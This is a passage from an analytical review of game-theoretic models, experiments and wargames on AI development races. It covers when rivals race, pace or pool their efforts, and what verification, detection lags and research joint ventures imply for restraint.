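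In the formulas, pausing works like slow, careful development. A mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence safely and taking the prize, and a state that pauses against an equal, racing rival keeps an 18% chance of getting there first. The safe harmony region depends on this chance. If a paused state could not win at all, pausing alone would do nothing to reduce the 15% risk, and mutual racing would be stable at every value of *C*.

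### How much danger a second racer adds

We can compare the two models by separating the danger one racer creates from the danger a second one adds. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer adds no danger, though they acknowledge that the game would change if it did. Let *c* now be the danger from a single racer, *d* the extra danger from a second, and *G* the value of better odds, as before. A state races against a restrained rival if *G* exceeds *c*, and against a racing rival if *G* exceeds *d*.

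| | Second racer adds little (*d* < *G*) | Second racer adds much (*d* > *G*) |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer adds little (*c* < *G*)** | Both race | One races and the other holds back |
| **First racer adds much (*c* > *G*)** | Stag hunt | Both hold back |

The size of *d* depends on what the danger is. If only the first superintelligence can cause a catastrophe, a second careless racer matters only when it wins. But the preprint includes the caveat that a loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. If two racing states each eventually built one, with an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28%. The second racer would add 13 percentage points to the risk, almost as much as the first. A danger great enough to deter a state from racing alone would then usually deter it from joining a race too, and restraint would need much less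 trust.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, partly because extinction may be far worse than domination by the rival. If it is, even a small increase in the probability of extinction, *d*, could outweigh the better odds of avoiding domination.

### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

These models represent the danger as a number, but advocates of restraint also have to explain why that number should be large. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that they say any argument for racing needs. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational and know this. They argue that both assumptions make racing dangerous for the state that does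 it.

If a state races to build advanced AI, a rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the state's data centres or chip factories before the project finishes. The racing state can avoid this only if the rival doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can win. A project of the required scale is unlikely to stay secret, and if the rival thinks it can win, the racing state can't be sure of victory. Even if the project succeeds, the state has to keep the system under control, because a system able to defeat a superpower could also destroy its maker. Whoever controls it would hold more power at home than democratic checks could contain.

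Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Their argument supports this conclusion better than a simple warning about races would, because all three dangers they describe threaten even a state that races alone and could make racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

Leaders may not find all of these dangers equally persuasive. Concentrated power harms citizens, but leaders who expect to hold it may count it as a benefit. Experts also disagree about the danger of war. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable. Loss of control would harm leaders along with everyone else, but Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate how likely it is. A state weighs both the severity and the likelihood of a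 catastrophe against the value of better odds of winning the race, so severity alone can't determine whether restraint is the better choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the expected harm is larger. Besides loss of control, they list misuse of an obedient AGI, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work on alignment, meaning making AI act as its developers intend, would by itself address only loss of control. Faster development also leaves less time for that work. At twice the speed, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

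They also doubt that the winner would gain complete dominance. Dominance may require a lead of many generations, and rivals can steal models or sabotage projects before the lead grows that large. These doubts explain the table in which racing alone scores the same as mutual restraint. Their last table raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, compared with 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The game is then a true stag hunt, and holding back is better if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in three.

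Part of the increase comes from joint work by the states, such as developing safety techniques and ways to prevent misuse, so the final table combines restraint with limited pooling. The table may also understate the case for restraint. If winning brings less dominance, losing should do less harm, yet the payoff from holding back alone stays at 0 throughout. Raising it to 0.5 would lower the required confidence from one-third to one-fifth.

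Babic and Wong have a more modest stag in mind: trade in AI and the avoidance of mistakes, such as one side overestimating the other's military threat and escalating. These gains are unlikely to restrain a government that expects the winner to dominate the world, so the case for restraint has to rest mainly on the danger of losing control.

### When states doubt the danger or each other

A state acts on the risk it believes in, so two governments can agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be and still disagree about whether to race. Given a 15% risk from racing, the equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 can sustain a mutual pause if *C* is at least 1.6. If a state instead puts the risk at 5% but expects the same advantage from speed, *C* would have to be at least 6.8 by the same formula. At 1%, it would have to be at least 38.

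In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one country that doubts the danger is enough to cause a race. Suppose *G* = 2, and one country believes that *c* is 3 while the other believes it is 1. The second country accelerates whatever the first does, so the first does better by accelerating too, despite its fear.

Both sides can also race when both fear the danger. Suppose both believe that *c* is 3, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other agrees, and expects a rival that disagrees to race. Holding back requires 67% confidence that the other agrees, so both race despite sharing the belief that would have made restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues assume identical perceptions, and accordingly stress that countries need common knowledge of the risks.

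*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* offers evidence that fear of losing control is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed a declaration later that year raising concerns about catastrophic risk. Polls found wide public support for caution. But this evidence reflects the views of experts and the public more than how leaders weigh the risk against a rival's victory. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain summary of the preprint, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven treats as a separate question whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today.

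The more recent evidence on leaders is mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a very high value for *W*. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could lead China to start racing too. This is a serious risk in a stag hunt, because a state that races makes its rival less confident of mutual restraint, and both may lose an equilibrium they prefer.

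A sceptic can accept all of this and still favour racing. China's apparent restraint might reflect a shortage of chips or a different industrial strategy, and could end when circumstances change. The argument that racing would provoke a rival is strongest when a state has heard only a rumour that the rival is racing, and much weaker once it has good evidence.

### Whether a close race helps a truce

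In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, and many in the United States called for a faster race. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues for cooperation instead. It imagines a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. The preprint, by contrast, says that preemption is the dominant strategy when states are close to parity.

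The two positions rest on different assumptions.

| | Goldstein and Salib | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* |
|---|---|---|
| **If both hold back** | The existing balance of power continues | One state still builds superintelligence and wins |
| **How they choose** | They can cancel the race together | Each chooses alone |
| **Attitude to risk** | States dislike gambling on domination | States compare average payoffs |
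| **Main danger** | Defeat by the rival | Loss of control |

The footrace argument is sound given its assumptions. Parity makes a truce easier to sign because neither side expects to do better by racing. Suppose dominance is worth 1, defeat −1 and the present balance 0. At parity, a race is worth 0 on average to each side, so any dislike of risk makes a truce better for both. A leader with a 90% chance of winning expects 0.8 from racing and would refuse a truce unless it greatly feared the 10% chance of defeat.

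Goldstein and Salib's second argument is weaker. They suggest that AI competition may have "momentum", so that each further step ahead is worth more than the last, and infer that investment brings the smallest return when rivals are level. That is true of a single step. But suppose a lead of one step is worth 1, two steps 4 and three steps 9. A state that looks only one step ahead expects to gain 1, while a state that plans to keep going could gain 9. Momentum could therefore make rivals compete fiercely from a level start.

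The preprint's formulas support its claim about parity less than its text suggests. At exact parity, racing is the only stable outcome when *C* is below 1.6. This threshold rises to about 3.1 when the lead is 0.13 and falls below its parity level only when the lead exceeds 0.19. The incentive to preempt is therefore strongest when one state is narrowly ahead, because a sprint worth 0.15 can then put the trailing state just in front.

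Parity, by contrast, allows a mutual pause at the lowest level of danger, 1.6, but also allows mutual racing to persist up to the highest, 8.9. Between these values, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Goldstein and Salib are right that parity makes a truce more attractive, provided the states have some way to agree on one and keep it. If they have no way to do so and *C* is between 4.3 and 8.9, a modest lead of 0.1 is safer than parity, because the leader pauses out of self-interest and the laggard then does better to pause as well.

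Goldstein and Salib also propose going beyond a truce. The United States and China would jointly run a frontier laboratory, with equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue from its profits. Pooling resources this way is meant to give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time, so that neither gains a sudden advantage. It would work only while the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every national one, so each government would still need to know that the other was not hiding a better model.

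## How restraint can last: observation, retaliation and experiments

A party that holds back needs some assurance that its rival is doing the same, whether or not they share a laboratory. If each can watch the other and change pace, a firm that speeds up may soon lose its advantage because its rival speeds up too. Economists have worked out when this prospect keeps two firms from racing and how quickly each must discover a breach. Experiments and wargames offer some evidence on whether people behave this way. Nearly all of this work concerns restraint, and only the wargames also let players build AI together.

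### Two firms and a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Their paper takes up a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for developers to "pace the frontier". In their model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum). It can change speed at any moment, whereas in their earlier *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stopped could not restart.

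Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows. Safety, meaning progress in alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed outruns it. A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the safety line. Once that firm is above the line, a disaster can happen at any time, and its probability per unit of time, called the hazard, never falls as the firm moves further above the line. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firm pauses above the line, the danger remains until safety catches up.

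Before any disaster, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with "pacing", in which both firms advance at speed *g* along the safety line and face no danger. If both slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α from its own progress but gets back (1 − *g*)β because its rival has slowed too. The net cost is (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows while its rival races gives up the full (1 − *g*)α. These two costs are the cutoffs in the main theorem:

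| Effective hazard | Both always race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Cannot last |
| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The theorem requires each firm's strategy to be its best choice from every position, including when it is ahead. Universal racing does not meet this requirement above the upper cutoff, because a leader on the safety line would do better to slow down for a while. When the firms are level, one firm slowing alone makes neither safer, because the faster firm determines the danger.

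In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, so both racing and pacing are possible at an effective hazard of 0.9. If a firm's initial profit rate is 1, permanent pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 and permanent racing 1/(2 + 0.9) = 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing.

Neither firm can bring about restraint alone. Suppose one firm is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to *g*, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and slowing down yields it 0.3396 in total. Racing from the start yields 0.3448, so the leader races. But if the rival started pacing once it had caught up, slowing down would yield the leader about 0.370. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

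### Starting close enough to the line

Even if pacing is an equilibrium, firms may be unable to reach it from where they are. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, evenly matched firms that are slightly above the line both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race forever, because a long pause would cost too much profit while leaving them exposed to disaster.

In the example, if the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the line, level firms will pause only when they are within about 0.06 of it. Safety closes that gap in 0.12 units of time, where one unit is the time a firm at full speed would take to multiply its profit by about seven if its rival stood still. If that takes a year, the firms will accept a pause of about six weeks at most. The basin of attraction of pacing therefore includes every level start below the line but only a narrow strip above it. Two firms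 that would have paced if they had recognised the danger earlier may race if they recognise it late.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the line. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9 is above both, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

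### What retaliation can enforce

The firms could also support pacing with a grim trigger, racing forever after any breach, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues. The threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under this condition, permanent pacing is possible exactly when it is worth at least as much as mutual racing. With their profit formula, this gives the trigger the same lower cutoff as before, 0.5 in the example.

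A harsher threat would not lower this cutoff, because a firm that starts level on the safety line can always race and earn at least the mutual-racing payoff, whatever its rival does. Retaliation can therefore sustain a truce only if the truce is worth at least as much to both firms as racing.

The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are patient enough and the hazard is moderate, there are equilibria in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would from pacing.

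### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the analysis so far, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In practice, developers build AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

A firm that breaks the truce can race undetected for a period *L*, the detection lag, while its rival continues at speed *g*. When the rival finds out and starts racing, the first firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* and keeps it. The longest lag that still sustains pacing is the one at which breaking the truce is worth as much to a firm as pacing.

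The result requires a ceiling on the hazard, so again let the hazard be a constant λ above the line. With the other numbers from the example, a breach is worth

(1 − *x*)/(1.5 + λ) + *x*/(2 + λ), where *x* = e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*).

The first term is the profit earned while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit after it reacts. Setting the sum equal to 0.4, the value of pacing, gives the longest lag:

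| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time | If one unit is a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 7 months |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.9 and the longest lag, the firm that breaks the truce gains a lead of 0.30, which makes its profit about 36% higher than if the two firms were racing with neither ahead. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, breaking the truce brings no net gain even if the rival never reacts, so pacing needs no monitoring. Quick detection matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

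The months in the table are only illustrative. The firms in the example are extremely impatient: they value profit one unit of time from now at 5% of profit today. If the discount rate were 1.5 instead of 3, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would rise from 0.61 to 1.4.

Verification would therefore have to measure what a developer has built internally, since waiting for a release creates the lag. Inspectors would also have to report early enough for the rival to complete its response within the limit, because a firm that has been holding back may need months to move staff and chips into a faster programme. If the internal model speeds up its owner's research, the hidden lead will grow faster than in these calculations and the limit will be shorter.

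The firms would also need to agree on where the safety line is. Both firms know its position in the model, but real developers could sincerely disagree about whether a new system has crossed it. Under a grim trigger, a false alarm ends cooperation permanently, just as a real breach does.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) that tracks research inside a firm. A firm may benefit from admitting one, because its rival can then hold back without fearing that the firm has a hidden programme.

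### When a shared loss changes behaviour

In Tan's preemption model, a state bears the loss from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the loss cancels when the state compares the two. The same can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the firms are level and one is certain to race, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down. With any detection lag, it is therefore an equilibrium for both to race from a level start, however high the hazard.

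A firm holds back because of the shared loss only when its own choice affects the danger. A leader can reduce the danger for a time by slowing down, and evenly matched firms can avoid it altogether if each expects the other to respond to its pace. These firms hold back only to protect their own profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to others.

These results are less certain with more than two firms. A third developer that refused to slow down could cross the safety line alone and expose the other two to the danger they were trying to avoid. The model also takes the speed of safety progress as given, so firms cannot increase it by moving staff from capability research to safety research. Slower development might also give safety researchers fewer advanced models to study. The firms never build anything together, and development costs them nothing, so the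 model leaves out the main financial reason for pooling.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the contest never ends, so a rival always has time to retaliate. A decisive victory would remove the threat of retaliation.

### Copying a rival in a repeated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that ends when a developer completes the *W* steps needed to reach AI supremacy in some field. Safe development costs more and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development moves at a higher speed *s*. The fastest developer earns a benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

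Han and colleagues simulate a population in which players follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. Conditionally safe players start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Players tend to imitate those who earn more.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs all other payoffs. Measured in units of the prize divided by *W*, two safe players average 1/2 each per round. Two unsafe players finish sooner but may lose everything, so they average *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. Mutual safety is better for both when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. An unsafe player facing a safe one wins the whole prize and averages *s*(1 − *p*), leaving the safe player with almost nothing. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety is therefore better only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

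If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all players would do better if they developed safely, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. Below 33%, they all do better by taking the risk. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the players' own earnings, so this does not show that the public would benefit from the risk.

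Adding the conditional strategy does not change these thresholds. A conditional player takes its first step safely, falls behind an unsafe rival, and then only matches the rival's speed. The rival keeps its lead and wins, just as a firm keeps the lead it built before anyone detected its breach. Copying helps more in a very long race, where the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize. In such a race, if outside monitoring rarely detects unsafe conduct, conditional players do better against unsafe players than always-safe players do.

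### How people played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han tested a short version of this race on people. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round a player chose safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5. Each player then saw what the other had chosen. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

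The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned small amounts each round, and unsafe choices paid more. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had made an unsafe choice, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

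These are the expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under the rules, if each player makes the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

With these payoffs, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, but both safe and unsafe play can be equilibria at the two higher levels. When the maximum risk is 60%, a player needs to be 68% confident that the rival will play safe before doing the same. At 90%, the player needs almost no confidence, so we might expect much safer play than at 60%.

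From the second round on, players acted unsafely 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance and found no significant difference. They also measured players' willingness to take risks with a choice among six gambles, and it did not predict unsafe play.

Players acted unsafely more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group facing a maximum risk of 60% and 43% of the group facing 90%. The difference in unsafe behaviour is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

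The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because, under the rules, a single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize against a rival that is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that round carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. A little unsafe play is therefore profitable at every risk level, although constant unsafe play is not. Real developers may face a similar temptation if a small shortcut can put them just ahead.

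Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns they had not registered in advance. In a simple version of their analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafely were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. This fits with people retaliating or trying to keep up. In their registered statistical model, which allows for differences between pairs, the link after a player's own safe choice is weaker and just misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

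The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. Among players who had just been safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this result is significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates show the opposite, with those who were ahead more likely to stay unsafe.

The experiment shows that restraint can fail even when rivals see each other's choices and can respond in the next round. It tests only part of Fudenberg and Koh's explanation, because a setback harmed only one player. The players were also strangers competing for a £2 prize, with no chance to talk, sign an agreement or build a reputation. A company with shareholders, regulators and years of contact with its rivals might behave very differently.

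### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-player race with seven language models. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 made the unsafe choice 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%.

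Similar averages can come from different behaviour. Pham and colleagues compared the races with eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the human players, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. The best predictor of unsafe choices was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

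Pham and colleagues also compared this behaviour with a model that Domingos and Han had built from four simple strategies. At its main settings, the model predicts unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. At the highest level, people played unsafe far more often than the model predicts. Domingos and Han had matched the human data more closely by assuming that differences in earnings have little effect on which strategies players imitate. This assumption fits noisy behaviour but explains little about why people chose as they did.

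It is also unclear how well the language models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model in detail, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. This shows that a valid move is poor evidence of strategic reasoning, though it does not show that the larger models had the same problem.

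The wording of the prompt also mattered. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the figures were 63% when leading and 50% when last. These results describe particular models under particular instructions, so they give little reason to treat language models as substitutes for people in an experiment, and even less reason to treat them as substitutes for companies deciding how to develop AI.

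### Agreements in wargames

Wargames give players more of the options that real developers and governments have. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually played the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they chose policies and divided their research effort, and they could keep some actions secret. The most advanced technology in the game was "radically transformative AI", with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

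Teams agreed to slow down or jointly develop this technology in only a few games. The review counts the two kinds of agreement together, so it does not show whether pooling was more durable than restraint. After a treaty, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and at least one team with substantial research capacity usually chose to defect. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

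No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some players paused development earlier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that those games often ended better. This is consistent with the small basin of attraction in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where restraint is much easier to begin before the firms have moved far past the safety line.

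The players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But most groups came from Britain or the United States, often through circles already concerned about AI risk, so China's behaviour in the game mostly reflected what Western players imagined. The players also faced no real consequences for their choices.

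The evidence also depends heavily on three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and, with one other researcher, wrote the review. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They had also designed the game to have companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the rules partly account for how often races occurred.

The games also had a final turn, after which nobody could retaliate, and many of the defections came near the end. A final turn is more realistic than an open-ended model if transformative AI settles the contest, but if competition continues after it arrives, the games probably overstate how often agreements would fail.

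Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best outcomes require years of building trust and treaties with rigorous verification. But the games cannot test how well verification works, because the facilitators decided how easy it was to defect based on how much effort teams had put into verification.

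## What a joint project adds and who would agree to join it

A joint project requires more of rivals than restraint does, because they must contribute money, chips and methods, and agree on who owns and controls the result. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1980s as research joint ventures, in which firms do research together but still compete for customers. Their models show when joint decisions lead to more research than separate ones. Each party's decision to join also depends on what it could get by racing instead.

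### Research that leaks to a rival

An influential model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product at a price of *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their total output. Each firm's research lowers its own costs, and a fraction β of the benefit spills over to its rival. If one firm does an amount *x* of research and its rival does *y*, the first firm's cost per unit is

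*A* − *x* − β*y*.

The research itself costs γ*x*²/2, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. The firms choose their research first and then their output. If each sets its own research budget, both choose

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete on output, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

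The two amounts are equal when β is one half. Above that, joint decisions raise research, and below it they reduce research.

This happens because each firm's research affects the other. When a firm lowers its own cost by 1, its rival's cost falls by β, and the rival's output changes by (2β − 1)/3*b*. The rival gains from its own lower cost but loses sales to a stronger competitor. If β is above one half, the gain is larger. A firm choosing alone ignores this benefit and does too little research, while partners account for it. If β is below one half, the rival loses more than it gains, so partners agree to do less research than they would separately.

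The following figures use the two formulas with *a* = 200, *A* = 100, *b* = 1 and γ = 2. The cost reduction includes what each firm gets from its rival.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate decisions | Research per firm, joint decisions | Cost reduction, separate | Cost reduction, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 31.6 | 56.3 |
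| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 80.0 |

Joint decisions therefore slow research when little of it leaks to rivals and speed it up when much does. In D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, research only lowers costs, so they treat more of it as better for society. For AI, the faster progress in the lower half of the table might also bring more danger.

In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that β is higher for general, early-stage research, which leaks more than specific development work. If this holds for AI, partners would spend more on basic ideas about how to train models and less on the detailed engineering that each could have kept secret.

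### Sharing results without sharing decisions

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, find that when firms share all their research results but set their research budgets separately, technology improves less and prices are higher than with no joint venture. A venture that also makes research decisions jointly gives consumers and producers the largest combined benefit when firms compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price.

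The table above comes from a slightly different model but shows why. Suppose the firms start sharing everything, which raises β from 0.2 to 1. If they still set their research budgets separately, each firm's research falls from 26.3 to 14.3 because it can use the other's discoveries, and the cost reduction falls from 31.6 to 28.6. Each firm's profit still rises from about 1,230 to 1,630, so the firms have a reason to share even though progress slows. If they also set their budgets jointly, the cost reduction rises to 80 and each firm's profit to 2,000.

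AI developers that shared findings but kept separate programmes might therefore slow down without agreeing to. But this depends on each being content to use the others' results, and a developer that wants to be first has less reason to wait for those results.

Two competing joint ventures are sometimes better than one. Kamien and Zang (1993) show in *Competing Research Joint Venture* that prices are sometimes lower when an industry splits into two ventures, with the members of each sharing results and deciding jointly, than when it forms a single venture.

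### What these models leave out

None of these models includes a disaster or a prize for finishing first. With a prize, spillovers would have to be higher before joint decisions increased research, because separate firms would do extra research to get ahead of each other and partners would not. The models also treat research as predictable. *Strategic Choice of Partners* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2000) points out that when success is uncertain, several independent attempts can make a discovery more likely, so duplicated work is not entirely wasted.

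Partners may also extend their cooperation from research to prices. When d'Aspremont and Jacquemin let the firms choose output jointly as well, research rises further but customers get less of the product. With β at 0.8 and the other numbers as before, the results are:

| What the firms decide jointly | Research per firm | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5 | 88 | 112 |
| Research | 31.3 | 104 | 96 |
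| Research and output | 37.8 | 84 | 116 |

There is some evidence that the chance to collude attracts firms to real research ventures. In 1993, the United States began offering more leniency to cartel members who confess, which made collusion riskier. After this change, firms became less likely to join research ventures.

American and European competition authorities have generally accepted joint research, except, according to Röller and colleagues, when a venture includes too much of an industry. The US Department of Justice said in 1985 that it would be concerned if too few firms remained outside to do competing research. A single AI project that included every leading developer would raise this concern, although it would also do the most to end a race.

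### When each side gains by joining

This example uses invented numbers to show who would join a project that has both a prize and a danger. A leader and a laggard can each spend 20 to build advanced AI, which is worth 100 if it succeeds. If they race, the leader wins 70% of the time, but there is a 30% chance of a disaster that destroys all the value. A joint project costs 20 in total and has a 10% chance of disaster.

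The leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 29. The laggard's is 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 1. The joint project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70, which is 40 more than their combined payoff from racing. Half of this surplus comes from paying for one project instead of two, and half from the lower risk of disaster.

Suppose they split the cost, so each pays 10. A partner with a share *s* of the prize expects 90*s* − 10. The joining condition is then:

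- The leader needs 90*s* − 10 ≥ 29, which is at least 43.3% of the prize.
- The laggard needs 90*s* − 10 ≥ 1, which is at least 12.2%.

These minimum shares add up to about 56%, so there are many divisions that both would accept.

The two parties would gain from a joint project even if its risk of disaster were higher than the 30% they face in a race, so their willingness to join doesn't show that the project is safer. The 20 they save on costs would offset the extra danger until the risk reached 50%, at which point the project would be worth no more than racing. People who bear the risk but receive none of the prize would not get this saving.

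### When the laggard is too weak to matter

Suppose the laggard's chance of winning falls from 30% to 10%. It would then expect 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −13 from racing, so it gives up. The leader can then run the only project, with a 10% chance of disaster, and expects 70. The joint project would be worth the same, so pooling adds nothing.

Once the laggard's chance of winning falls below 28.6%, it stops racing and the leader's outside option jumps from about 30 to 70. The laggard's bargaining power comes almost entirely from its ability to keep racing, so it has a reason to maintain a programme that barely breaks even, just to get the leader to offer it a share.

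A wider disaster could also make the laggard give up. Suppose a disaster lowers each side's payoff by an extra 10, whether or not that side is racing. At a 30% chance of winning, the laggard's expected payoff from racing is now −2. If it stays out, its expected payoff is −1, because the leader might still cause a disaster alone, so it prefers to drop out. The shared danger discourages racing in this example, but the leader again has no need for a partner.

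Röller and colleagues extend the model of Kamien and colleagues to firms with different costs. They find that a large firm gains less from a joint venture with a small rival, because excluding the rival increases the large firm's market share. If the firms differ enough, no venture forms. They also find that firms of similar size are more likely to join together, using data on American ventures registered under a 1984 law. Their work concerns product markets, but a leading AI developer has a similar reason to exclude a weak competitor.

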